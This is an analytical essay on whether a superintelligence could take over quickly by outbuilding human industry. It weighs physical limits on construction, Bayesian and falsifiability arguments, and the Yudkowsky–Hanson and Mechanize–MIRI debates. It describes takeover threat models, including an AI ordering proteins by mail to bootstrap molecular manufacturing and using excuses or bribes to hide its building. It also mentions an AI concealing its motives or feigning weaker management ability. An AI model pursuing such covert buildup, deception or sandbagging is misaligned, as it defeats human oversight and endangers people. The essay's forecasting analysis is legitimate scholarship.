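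Binder recalculates his grid assuming that every material takes only the minimum energy to make. With storage and 1,000 km of transmission, the payback time falls to 3.4 days, so the grid could not double in less than 2.4 days. Sending power only 100 km would cut the payback time to 1.4 days, so the 2.4-day limit applies only to the first design. Nanotechnology would need similar amounts of energy if it stored power overnight and sent it across a country. If it used power where it collected it, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days on energy grounds. All these limits allow much faster growth than a takeover within a few years would require.

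### Failures that a design leaves out

A machine can obey the laws of physics and still not work, and a paper design accounts only for the problems its author thought of.

Binder's grid relies on 36 processes. If each has a 95% chance of working as designed, and failures are independent, the chance that all 36 work is 16%. Armstrong and Sandberg answer this kind of worry about their own plan by noting that most of its steps have alternatives. If each of the 36 processes had one equally reliable alternative, the chance of finding a working version of every process would be 91%.

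Replacing failed processes with alternatives would take time, though. On average, about two of the original processes would fail. If engineers replaced them one at a time and each took three months, the work would take nearly six months, long enough for the finished grid to double eleven times. A superintelligence might fix several at once or foresee some of the failures, but it would still have to discover the others by running the equipment.

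Titanium shows how large the gap between physical limits and engineering practice can be. Producers use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, but every attempt to replace the present process has failed.

The NASA team wanted its factory to start work on the Moon early in this century. Nobody has built it, but this is only weak evidence against the design because nobody has paid for a serious attempt. The team also recommended first building a simple self-copying system in a laboratory. Engineers could do that now, and would find some of the failures the design does not account for.

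## Is "a superintelligence would not face that limit" an ad hoc rescue?

Known physical limits permit a far faster buildout than people manage, so the case for a fast takeover depends heavily on the claim that a superintelligence would not face the limits that slow human builders. Sceptics have reason to distrust this claim, because people who use it to answer the objection that robots spread slowly could use it just as well if robots spread at half the present rate. Philosophers call an assumption ad hoc when people add it only to save a theory from contrary evidence, with no independent support or test. But scientists often add assumptions to save theories, and some have turned out to be true.

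### What slow robots contradict

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody can test a physical hypothesis on its own. An astronomer who uses Newton's law of gravity to predict where a planet will be must also assume the masses of the other planets, the accuracy of the telescope and the absence of any unknown body nearby. These extra assumptions are called auxiliary hypotheses, and a theory makes no testable predictions without them. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, Newton's law or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false, but logic alone can't show which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

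The fast-takeover claim does not by itself imply anything about this year's robot sales. A sceptic who treats slow sales as a failed prediction has to add an auxiliary hypothesis, roughly that the speed of building depends little on who directs it. If that is true and a takeover needs a lot of building, a superintelligence would be slow too. The sceptic keeps this hypothesis and rejects the fast-takeover claim, while defenders of the claim reject the hypothesis by saying that a superintelligence would not face the same limit. Both choices are logically consistent, so the dispute is about which is more reasonable.

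### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers faced a similar choice twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

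Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory. Its closest point to the Sun shifted by about 40 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, and after an amateur reported seeing a planet there, astronomers named it Vulcan. They searched for decades but never confirmed that it existed. By the early twentieth century some defenders of Newton's theory instead attributed the shift to thin clouds of dust around the Sun. Einstein explained it in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

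Karl Popper's rule would have allowed both planets at first. He accepted an added hypothesis if it made the theory easier to test, and astronomers could look for either planet with a telescope. He objected to additions that made testing harder, such as a dust cloud whose density astronomers could adjust until it produced the right shift.

Imre Lakatos preferred to judge a whole series of changes to a theory. He called a series progressive if each change predicted something new and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if the changes only explained facts already known. Neptune was a success by that standard. Vulcan gave astronomers something new to look for, but they never found it, and the dust proposed in its place gave them less to look for.

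Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, ask how to share out the blame for a failed prediction. Michael Strevens (2001) considered a theory h and an auxiliary hypothesis a that together imply something false. If the failure matters only because it rules out the combination, the new probability of h is

P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a|h)),

where P(a|h) is the probability of the auxiliary if the theory is true. Suppose an astronomer was 95% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure that no unknown planet was disturbing Uranus. After the failed prediction, Newton's theory drops only to 88%. But if the astronomer had been 99% sure that there was no such planet, Newton's theory would drop to 16%.

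With the first set of numbers, the same calculation would have favoured Vulcan. Vulcan was a reasonable guess in 1859 but became a poor one as searches failed and the replacement hypotheses grew vaguer. For slow robots, the result depends entirely on how sure people should have been that it hardly matters who directs them. Someone who was nearly certain of this should largely abandon the fast-takeover claim, while someone who always doubted it, with good reason, can keep most of their confidence in the claim.

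These accounts suggest four tests for the exemption clause: whether people held it before the objection arose, whether anything else supports it, whether it leads to new predictions, and whether those who use it say which limits would remain.

### Which came first, the exemption or the objection?

Nobody can have invented an assumption to deal with an objection that came later. The British mathematician I. J. Good was already making part of the claim in the early 1960s. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected intelligent machines to cause an explosive development in science and to design robots that would put people out of work. He thought the machines would coordinate better than human committees, which have to use "the slow medium of speech". His paper of 1965, the subject of History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the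 Technological Singularity*, introduced an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone's intellectual activities. (In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He was wrong about when the machines would arrive, which is no test of what they could do.)

Yudkowsky (2006) applied the exemption directly to industry. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that AI does not belong on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because a tall enough skyscraper doesn't start doing its own engineering. He also sketched how an AI might build without factories. Once it had worked out how proteins fold, it would email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, receive proteins by post, and have somebody mix them into a primitive molecular machine that could build better ones. He imagined this taking about a week.

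Two years later, Hanson (2008) raised an objection about physical production, arguing in *Whither Manufacturing?* that production often stays in big central plants because they are cheaper. Throughput grows roughly with a plant's volume, while much of the cost grows with its surface area, so a tank twice as large in every dimension holds eight times as much for about four times the cost. Hanson told Yudkowsky that the more manufacturing depends on such plants, the harder it is for an AI to build what it needs for a takeover unnoticed.

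Yudkowsky replied that a socially skilled AI could find "good excuses or bribes to cover nearly anything". He added that a few mail-order proteins might be enough, since ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are fairly general factories and can copy themselves. Hanson marvelled at how much intelligence this assumed, since a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

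The protein route was in the 2006 chapter, so Yudkowsky did not invent it to answer Hanson. Others later repeated the general claim. A contributor to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) expected a superintelligence to develop advanced molecular manufacturing quickly, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed the mail-order scenario. All of these predate Hossenfelder's 2024 complaint that everything people have to do is very slow, so the exemption clause easily passes this test.

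Passing it doesn't count for much, though, because a claim can be too vague to test from the start. The early statements also mostly describe a different route, in which the AI bypasses human industry with nanotechnology. In the 2020s, Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team instead described the AI taking over factories and building robots. Unlike the retreat from Vulcan to dust, this apparent retreat gives people more to check, because the newer version is slower and names specific obstacles, such as permits and finance.

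### Whether anything else supports it

The best independent evidence concerns thinking speed. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares computer chips with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, whereas a neuron fires about a hundred times at most. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand switches in a row, a chip that switched a billion times a second could do it 10,000 times as fast:

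1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

This supports exempting a superintelligence from delays that consist of thinking, such as design and scheduling, but not from physical delays, such as waiting for a furnace to heat up. The relevant principle is Amdahl's law, as a reader of the forum post *Total Nano Domination* pointed out. The part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the total speed-up, so process time limits how much a factory can speed up.

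Support is uneven for the other human limits, as the earlier comparison of coordination, regulation, capital and skill showed. Toyota's management halved the hours of labour per car at a plant that General Motors had run, which shows that a director can matter a great deal, but there is no similar evidence that a better director could get a government to waive a public consultation.

Hanson thought this lack of testing was the main problem with Yudkowsky's forecasts. He argued that new theories are very easy to invent, so people should test them where they know a lot before applying them where they know little. He preferred ideas from fields such as growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking them against data.

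Yudkowsky answered that the same history can fit several theories. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, might describe progress per calendar year, per dollar invested, or per unit of thought by human researchers. These theories give different forecasts if the researchers start to think faster. He asked what would have happened to Moore's law if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest computers since 1970. Hanson pointed to an economic model of his own that included machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that it allowed for cheaper workers but not faster ones, and asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as tested.

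Hanson's rule seems right, but Yudkowsky was right that it should be applied fairly. The claim that robots will spread at the human rate under any director is also a theory that nobody has tested without human directors.

### Blanket and itemised exemptions

People exempt a superintelligence from limits on human builders in two ways. Some make the blanket claim that none of those limits would apply. Others make an itemised claim, naming one delay and giving a reason why it would shrink.

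Suppose a county takes 12 months to approve a factory. A forecaster says a superintelligence would get approval in three months, because the county spends the other nine sending faulty applications back for correction. The forecaster can test this without a superintelligence, since ordinary software or a very careful lawyer could produce nearly faultless applications.

| Approval time for faultless applications | Blanket form | Itemised form |
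|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Compatible | Supported |
| 11 months | Compatible, since no superintelligence applied | Refuted, since corrections took little of the time |

Someone who holds the blanket form can accept either result. Even after a superintelligence arrived, they could explain an 11-month wait by saying that it had chosen to wait, or that a system that had to wait was not a true superintelligence. The second excuse would make the clause true by definition, so nobody could learn from it how fast factories will go up.

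The forecaster who made the itemised claim could also try to rescue it, perhaps by adding that a superintelligence would persuade the county to hire more officials. This new item would need its own evidence. One such change might be a fair correction, but a fifth after four failures would be what Lakatos called degenerating.

Itemising also makes it possible to be partly wrong. Take the invented 36-month factory project again, with 12 months of process time and 24 months of human-made delay, and split the delay equally between coordination, regulation, capital and skill. If each six-month delay has a 70% chance of vanishing, the expected duration is

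12 + 0.3 × 24 ≈ 19 months.

All four delays have to vanish for the project to take only 12 months. If they are independent, the chance of that is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Someone who uses the blanket form in effect treats that outcome as certain.

Yudkowsky specifies some of the steps in his protein route, and in 2006 he correctly forecast one of them. AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins. But predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing proteins that assemble into a factory, and nobody has demonstrated the later steps. The chapter is also vague where the plan might fail. Yudkowsky suggests that with thousands of years of subjective thinking time he might find a better way, perhaps by using electrical fields to alter chemical reactions, but admits that he doesn't know. It is reasonable to expect a smarter mind to find options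 that he missed. But the failure of any particular option would not refute this expectation, so it has the same weakness as the blanket form.

The reader who mentioned Amdahl's law also listed the speed of light and the second law of thermodynamics, and thought that any upper bound on intelligence should affect the forecast. Everyone in this debate should accept those two physical limits, but they are the least useful to name because they permit almost any speed of interest. Forecasting a buildout over three years requires saying whether welding, shipping or the wait for transformers would still limit the pace. Davidson and Hadshar do this fairly well by keeping human adaptability as a limit on AI-directed labour and basing their first doubling of robots on existing physical technology.

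The blanket form has one good use. In his chapter, Yudkowsky recommends it to people who design safeguards, as a conservative assumption about what an AI could do. Assuming that an AI can get around any obstacle adds a safety margin, just as a bridge engineer may plan for a 60-tonne lorry without predicting that one will come. It is a mistake to use that assumption as evidence that an AI would overcome the obstacles within three years.

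### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025), by three founders of the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar complaint about a different claim. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that today's training methods would give a superintelligence alien preferences and lead it to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, though they agree it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that already exists.

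Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour reveals little about what an AI wants, because developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They also think the book's examples of bad AI behaviour, such as blackmail and flattery, look distinctly human.

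The essay does not argue that building will be slow. Two of its three authors, Erdil and Besiroglu, had earlier given explosive economic growth this century about even odds.

The charge of ad hoc rescue has less force against itemised claims about building speed than against claims about an AI's motives. An AI might hide its motives by behaving well, but it can't easily make a half-finished factory look finished. It could pretend to be a worse manager than it is, so a slow project would not prove that it lacked the ability to go faster, but a fast project would be hard to fake. Furnace times, energy needs and machine requirements also limit what a forecaster can say about building, while nothing comparable limits speculation about motives. The charge applies almost unchanged to the blanket claim that a superintelligence would not face a given limit, because that claim doesn't cover any AI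 weaker than a superintelligence.

The essay comes closest to the question of speed when it discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs strong enough to defeat everyone. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. People would have time to notice and correct problems if an AI needed several years of visible building before it could win, but not if it could do everything in a week with proteins ordered by mail. So anyone who argues that there will be only one try because "a superintelligence would not face that limit" needs more than that general claim.

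Critics of the essay made several replies, and they carry over to building speed with mixed success.

- **Weak systems test little.** S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that no known model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. Likewise, no AI yet runs a supply chain from mine to robot, so the absence of an industrial explosion is no surprise on either view. But AIs can already prepare applications and schedules, and an itemised claim about those tasks should hold for them too.
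- **Logical arguments count as well as data.** A reader of the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that if a person can devise a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to worry that a future AI might use it. Binder's growth calculation is a logical argument of this sort, and nobody needs a superintelligence to check it. It still needs evidence for its premise that robots will do all the work.
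- **Endpoints are easier to predict than the path.** Yudkowsky has answered complaints about missing predictions in this way. He has a point, since anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without knowing the moves. It helps someone who says that a superintelligence would eventually build faster than people. It doesn't help someone who says that this would take two years instead of ten, because a date is a prediction about the path.

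### When the slow side moves to a new bottleneck

People who expect a slow buildout can protect their view in much the same way, by naming a new limit each time one is overcome. If robots become clever enough for factory work, the new limit can be the supply of gears. If gear makers expand, it can be electricity, and after that copper, permits or customers.

Removing one bottleneck does sometimes expose another. For example, data centre developers who burn gas on site to avoid waiting for the grid then need a gas supply. Jones's work on weak links also gives a general reason to expect this. The belief that another bottleneck will appear therefore has better independent support than the belief that a superintelligence would escape them all.

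As early as 1962, the editor of Good's essay suggested in a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to solve them. His example was psychical research, which was perhaps a weak choice.

Growth can become explosive even if a sceptic can correctly name a bottleneck at every stage. A colony of bacteria that doubles every half-hour has a bottleneck too. Suppose the electricity grid lets an industry grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, while the supply of transformers would allow a factor of 2 and the supply of chips a factor of 3. The industry doubles every 20 months while the grid is the tightest limit. If builders get around the grid, it doubles every year. If they also solve the transformer shortage, it doubles in under eight months, and chips are then the limit.

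The remedy for sceptics is the same as for the fast side. Denain and Rivière named a particular part, the precision reducer, and estimated how many humanoid robots the present supply of these gears allows and how far a jump in demand could raise that supply. Manufacturers could soon prove either estimate wrong, by designing a joint that doesn't need these gears or by failing to expand production. A sceptic who thinks gears will hold robots back should say in advance how many robots would prove otherwise, and whether passing that number would shorten their forecast, since a forecast that wouldn't change doesn't depend on gears.

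## Whether any present rate could refute a fast takeover or only change its odds

No rate at which people build today can strictly refute the fast-takeover claim, because it is about what could happen once a superintelligence exists, and none does. A statement like "if A happens, B will follow" is false only if A happens and B doesn't. Suppose an engineer predicts that a new engine would take a train to 300 miles an hour. Timing trains with the old engine might make the prediction look unlikely but can't contradict it.

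Present rates could refute a forecast of a fast takeover if the forecast also makes a claim about the years before superintelligence. For example, if someone predicts that the number of robots in the world will be doubling every year by 2028 under human management, the robotics federation's next few reports could refute that prediction.

The slow view is easier to refute. If human-run companies doubled the world's stock of robots in a year, that would refute the view that a superintelligence would need decades, because almost nobody disputes that a superintelligence could do at least as well as people if people let it. Slow human building wouldn't refute the fast view in the same way, because nobody on either side thinks human performance is an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do.

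### What could refute each version of the fast view

People who argue for a fast buildout may be claiming that it is physically possible, that a superintelligence would achieve it, that it would do so by a certain date, or that a takeover depends on it. Different evidence would refute each claim.

Only a limit that holds for every possible method could show that a fast buildout is physically impossible, and the known limits are far too loose for that.

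The claim that a superintelligence would build quickly could be refuted after one arrived, most clearly if it had enough machines, permission and a motive to build quickly but still took decades. A superintelligence that never tried to build quickly would not refute the claim. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as permission and as enough machines.

A date makes the claim much easier to test. Suppose that, on the fast view, a superintelligence that is free to build will multiply the world's robots eightfold within three years, and is equally likely to reach that point in each of the three. On the slow view, the chance of this is 2% each year. Someone who starts out undecided between the two views should then revise their odds as follows.

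| Years without eightfold growth | Chance of this on the fast view | Chance of this on the slow view | Probability of the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 98% | 40% |
| 2 | 33% | 96% | 26% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% | 0% |

The first two years only lower the claim's odds, and the third refutes it. If someone says "a few years" without giving a number, no particular year quite refutes the claim.

A single takeover without new factories would refute the claim that a takeover depends on a buildout. Statistics about how fast people build can't refute that claim, because they don't measure how much building a takeover needs.

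The fast-takeover claim is that a superintelligence *could* gain control quickly. Even thirty years of good behaviour would not contradict that, since a system may be able to do something it has no wish to do.

### Kokotajlo and Randall on falsifiability

In 2024 MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, set out its plan to persuade governments to shut down frontier AI development. Matthew Barnett complained in the comments, much as he and his colleagues do in their essay, that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before a catastrophe. The argument was about human extinction, but it led to a dispute over the meaning of "unfalsifiable", which applies equally to predictions of how fast a superintelligence could build.

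After talking it over with Barnett in person, Daniel Kokotajlo posted his own view. He argued that falsifiability is a "symmetric two-place relation", which holds between two theories the way being the same height holds between two people. On this account, "X is unfalsifiable" is shorthand for "X and its rival Y make the same predictions", so Y is just as unfalsifiable as X. He argued that people who prefer Y should say that they found it more plausible to begin with and don't expect to see anything that would change their minds.

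Martin Randall replied that falsifiability is not symmetric. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he won't. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would refute the second theory, but if he didn't, that would refute neither. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a second coming is a little evidence against the first theory, and that enough such days would nearly refute it.

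Randall then suggested that they were using different definitions. In the ordinary sense, a theory is falsifiable if some observation could logically contradict it. He would call two theories that make the same predictions "indistinguishable". Kokotajlo thought this was a very good point, but noted that the ordinary definition is so strict that the main theories of cosmology fail it, because they assign a tiny probability to almost any experience and so no observation could contradict them. Randall thought that stating the background assumptions would solve this. He regarded falsifiability as a rough guide, like Occam's razor, to a better rule that favours hypotheses with a greater risk of being proved wrong.

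Both definitions are useful here. The fast and slow views can both predict that human-run automation will stay slow until superintelligence arrives. When they do, robot sales can't distinguish between them, and the fast side is no more to blame for this than the slow side. But Randall is right that some claims are easier to refute than others. One working example would refute the claim that no director could double the world's robots in a year, while no number of slow years would contradict the claim that some director could.

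Kokotajlo's definition is better for judging a particular statistic, because people using it must say which rival theory they have in mind. He complained that critics had first denied that AGI was coming, then accepted that it was, and then called the remaining claim, that it would kill everyone, unfalsifiable. A theory can pass tests against one rival without being tested against another. If AI systems become excellent at planning factories, for example, that counts against people who thought they never would, but not against people who always expected brilliant AI planners to spend years waiting for electrical transformers.

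Kokotajlo also thought talk of falsifiability was useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid predictions that differ from what their listeners already expect, while good forecasters look for such differences and bet on them. By this standard, he thought MIRI did better than the average intellectual but worse than some other people who worry about AI.

### Claims that are hard to check

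If being hard to test showed that a claim was false, it would refute both the claim that a superintelligence would build quickly and the claim that it would build slowly, since whatever stops people from testing one also stops them from testing the other.

Some claims that nobody could test have turned out to be true. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atoms, which for most of the theory's history were thought far too small to detect. Critics were right to worry about this, but it would have been crude to group atoms with the spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualism. The same paper says that falsifiability is "attained too cheaply". For instance, a forecast that the world will have exactly seven million industrial robots on 1 March 2029 is falsifiable, but nobody should believe it.

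A claim that is hard to check deserves less confidence, because passing tests is one of the main reasons to believe a claim. Suppose a claim starts at a 50% probability and passes two independent tests, each of which it was three times as likely to pass if true as if false. Its probability rises to 90%. A claim that nobody can test stays at 50% unless good arguments move it. This is a problem for anyone who is 95% sure either that a superintelligence would take over within three years or that it couldn't.

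A theory can still make definite predictions. Randall writes in *All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies* that calibration "is for forecasters, not for proposed theories". A useful theory has some chance of being false, so its predictions should look overconfident next to a careful forecaster's. Davidson and Hadshar can therefore propose that a robot economy would take about a year to double for the first time, and a forecaster can give their theory a one-in-three chance of being true.

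Some claims imply that they will be hard to test. One commenter on MIRI's post considered the claim that an AI pursuing almost any goal hard enough would kill everyone. Researchers could test this in a simple simulated world, but most such worlds contain no people who could die and no resources worth seizing. The claim would then be false in the simulation even if it were true in reality. Small tests of a robot economy can mislead in the opposite direction. An experiment in which an AI quickly assembles robots from parts it buys leaves out the foundries and mines, where the slowest steps might be.

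### How much should slow growth lower the odds?

Evidence that can't refute a claim can still make it less likely. How much less depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

Suppose that somebody gives the fast view a 50% chance, and human-run automation then grows slowly for another year. They think this had an 80% chance of happening if the fast view is true and a 90% chance if it is false. (Slow growth is a little less likely on the fast view because, if factories need very little process time, people have a better chance of speeding up too.) The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, and the new probability of the fast view is

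(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 47%.

If growth had been fast instead, the probability would have risen to 67%:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 67%.

Fast growth would have moved the estimate much further because it would have been more of a surprise. Slow growth had an overall chance of 85%, so the two possible results average out to the starting figure:

0.85 × 47% + 0.15 × 67% = 50%.

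They have to average out. Anyone who expects the evidence to lower their estimate, on balance, should lower it before the evidence comes in.

The commenter TurnTrout used this rule against MIRI. He argued that if its researchers had grown more confident because of what they observed, then different observations would have made them less confident, so their theory was falsifiable. Somebody replied that a mathematician can learn a new theorem without observing anything. That exception is fair and covers calculations such as Binder's, but it doesn't cover sales figures. People who cite the six-month doubling of humanoid robots in support of the fast view have to accept that slow growth would have counted against it. Sceptics who cite the slow growth of industrial robots can't dismiss the humanoids as irrelevant because they grew quickly.

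### Ten slow years or one

Ten independent observations of slow growth would multiply the odds of the fast view by 0.89 ten times, lowering its probability to about 24%. But observations of robot sales are rarely independent, because companies in Germany, Japan and America all buy from the same few manufacturers, and this year's robots are much like last year's.

Suppose slow growth depends mainly on whether robots are still too clumsy for most factory work. Growth is slow every year while they are, and otherwise each year has only a 20% chance of being slow. If the chance that robots are too clumsy is 75% on the fast view and 87.5% on the slow view, the probability of a single slow year is still 80% on the fast view and 90% on the slow view.

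| Slow years observed | Fast view, if the years are independent | Fast view, if clumsiness is the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 41% | 46% |
| 10 | 24% | 46% |

After the first year or two, the observer is almost sure that robots are clumsy, and further slow years only confirm it. Splitting the figures by country or industry wouldn't help much either, since the same cause would explain all of them.

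Some people who expect a fast takeover would say that both views predict the same robot sales. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so no amount of sales data can change the odds. This is reasonable for someone who thinks that sales depend entirely on today's prices, robots and managers, but that person can't then cite the humanoid boom as evidence for a fast takeover.

### Disagreements about what each view predicts

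The same observation can change two people's forecasts by very different amounts. In *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, Cotra gives an example from her discussions with Kokotajlo about when superintelligence will arrive. She says they probably agree that AI assistants able to shop and book meetings in 2024 would have been some evidence that it was coming soon, so the lack of such assistants was some evidence that it would take longer. The strength of that evidence depends on whether superintelligence by 2027 would have required good assistants in 2024. Many people strongly believe it would have, Kokotajlo hardly believes it at all, and Cotra is in between.

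The next table illustrates these three positions with invented numbers. In all three, the starting chance of superintelligence by 2027 is 50%, and the chance of good assistants in 2024 is 30% if superintelligence arrives later.

| How necessary were assistants? | Chance of assistants in 2024 if superintelligence comes by 2027 | Chance of superintelligence by 2027 after none appeared |
|---|---|---|
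| Very | 90% | 13% |
| Somewhat | 60% | 36% |
| Hardly | 35% | 48% |

These people could all reason correctly from the same fact and still disagree widely. To resolve their disagreement, they would have to argue about the causal claim in the middle column.

That column is easy to adjust after seeing the result. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of something like this, of arguing whenever new evidence seemed to challenge their views that their theories had been compatible with it all along. Both sides of the dispute about building could avoid the suspicion by writing down their percentages first. Kokotajlo has at least published a set of predictions years in advance, in *What 2026 Looks Like*.

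### Evidence that would move the odds further

One observation of the right kind can be worth dozens of ordinary ones. Suppose the fast side thinks a factory needs 2 months of process time and the slow side thinks it needs 6. Both expect human-made delay to average 24 months, with a standard deviation of 8 months, so they predict average building times of 26 and 30 months. If the times follow a bell curve, a factory that takes 30 months has a likelihood ratio of

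e^(−4² / (2 × 8²)) = e^(−0.125) = 0.88.

This is about as weak as the evidence from one slow year. Now suppose that engineers keep a log of when work was actually in progress, and measure the process time as 6 months with a standard error of one month. The likelihood ratio is

e^(−4² / (2 × 1²)) = e^(−8) = 0.0003.

Sixty-four independent factories, each built in 30 months, would shift the odds as far as this one log does. They would do so only because the two sides agree about human-caused delay, since completion dates alone can't separate that delay from process time.

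The log would still apply only to the present way of building factories, and a superintelligence might find another. Work that AI already directs would be better evidence of whether putting AI in charge instead of humans saves time.

### Does a takeover need new construction?

All of this evidence is about building, so it affects the odds of a takeover only to the extent that a takeover needs a lot of new physical capacity. The argument from slowness assumes this need as its third premise.

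Whether that premise is true depends partly on what counts as a takeover. An AI could conceivably control governments, companies and armies while people still ran the power stations. It would then be using existing capacity, and would need to build more mainly so that it could do without people. Alexander's point that a hostile AI would want its own industrial base before killing anyone applies to that later stage, which might come years after the AI gained control.

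Using existing assets could save a great deal of time. An AI that owned a thousand robots would need about eleven doublings to have as many as half of today's industrial robots. At the current doubling time of eight years, that would take about 90 years. An AI that controlled the companies which own those robots would have them immediately. (Most of them are arms fixed in place for a particular job, so they would be much less useful than the number suggests.)

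The premise can also be partly true. A takeover that relied mostly on existing capacity might still need four times as many capable robots as the AI had at the start, instead of a thousand times as many. If the number of robots doubled every year, that would take two years instead of ten.

AI might take over slowly even if it didn't have to outbuild anyone. In the comments on MIRI's post, Barnett said he expected the main risks from AI to come long after people had gradually handed over control and mostly stopped working, which he compared to handing the world to our children. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20% this century, but only about 1% in the five years after his comment.

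*Slopworld 2035* tells a story in which hype, overconfidence and greed lead people to lose control to AI that is less intelligent than they are. The story isn't about superintelligence, and *Slopworld 2035* says it probably won't happen. But it illustrates how people could choose to give machines power without a robot army forcing them to.

An AI that depends on people to hand over control has to wait for them. Governments pass laws slowly, and companies take time to trust a new system with important decisions. A superintelligence might persuade them to move faster, or a crisis might push them to. For this route, how fast organisations let AI make decisions is much better evidence than how fast they build factories. So someone who rejects the third premise still has to account for human slowness when arguing for a fast takeover.

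### Do extra routes protect the claim from being tested?

A sceptic may suspect that the fast side brings up other routes only when construction looks slow. Extra routes do make a claim less sensitive to any one piece of evidence. Let c be the chance that a superintelligence could take over within three years by building, and o the chance that it could do so in some other way. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one route would work is

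1 − (1 − c)(1 − o).

Suppose that new evidence about furnaces and supply chains lowers c from 30% to 10%.

| Chance that another route works | Chance of a fast takeover before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 44% | 28% |
| 60% | 72% | 64% |

The evidence matters a lot to someone who thinks construction is the only way, but not much to someone who thinks another route would probably work. That difference is reasonable, in the same way that a commuter who can also take a bus has less reason to worry about a train strike.

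A total that never moved would be suspicious. In the middle row, someone who still put the chance of a fast takeover at 44% after seeing the evidence would have to raise the probability of the other route from 20% to 38%. Slow furnaces are no reason to think that persuasion or hacking works better. Without other support, the increase is the kind of ad hoc rescue that sceptics complain about.

The philosopher Michael Huemer considers a similar manoeuvre in a discussion of whether we might be brains in vats. That hypothesis is compatible with almost any experience, so it predicts the experiences we actually have only weakly. A defender could add an extra assumption, chosen so that the combined theory predicts exactly those experiences. But the extra assumption has a cost. If the original theory gave the evidence a 10% chance, and the added assumption makes the evidence certain but had only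 a 10% chance of being true itself, the theory is no better off:

10% × 100% = 10%.

The same goes for a route to takeover that somebody invents after seeing slow construction. It may fit the evidence perfectly, but that's because the inventor designed it to.

Naming the routes in advance avoids this problem, just as itemising exemptions from human limits does. According to one commenter on MIRI's post, Soares says his case for a more than 80% chance of catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning it doesn't rely on a single chain of events. The commenter added that he didn't really know what the alternatives were. Without knowing them, other people can't work out which observations should lower the 80%, or by how much.

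## What projects directed by AI show so far

Projects directed by AI are better evidence in this dispute than projects directed by people, because the dispute is about what happens when an AI replaces a human director. Having an AI direct a job that people have also directed can also reveal delays caused by traits all human directors share, such as the need for sleep. Researchers can't separate those delays from the time the process itself takes by using only records of human-run projects.

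If a laboratory job takes ten hours when people direct it and four when an AI does, with the same instruments and method, then people caused at least six hours of delay. If the AI also took ten hours, the result would be harder to interpret, because the process itself might need all ten hours, or the AI might have wasted as much time as the people did. The comparison also depends on what people still do, because an AI that waits for somebody to load a machine is partly delayed by that person.

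### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Some laboratories have automated both the planning of experiments and most of the physical handling. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a system called AutoDNA designs and runs DNA experiments from a single typed request. Robotic arms carry samples between more than 20 types of instrument, while people restock the chemicals and service the hardware. According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), the system ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster and matched experts' yields in making DNA with enzymes.

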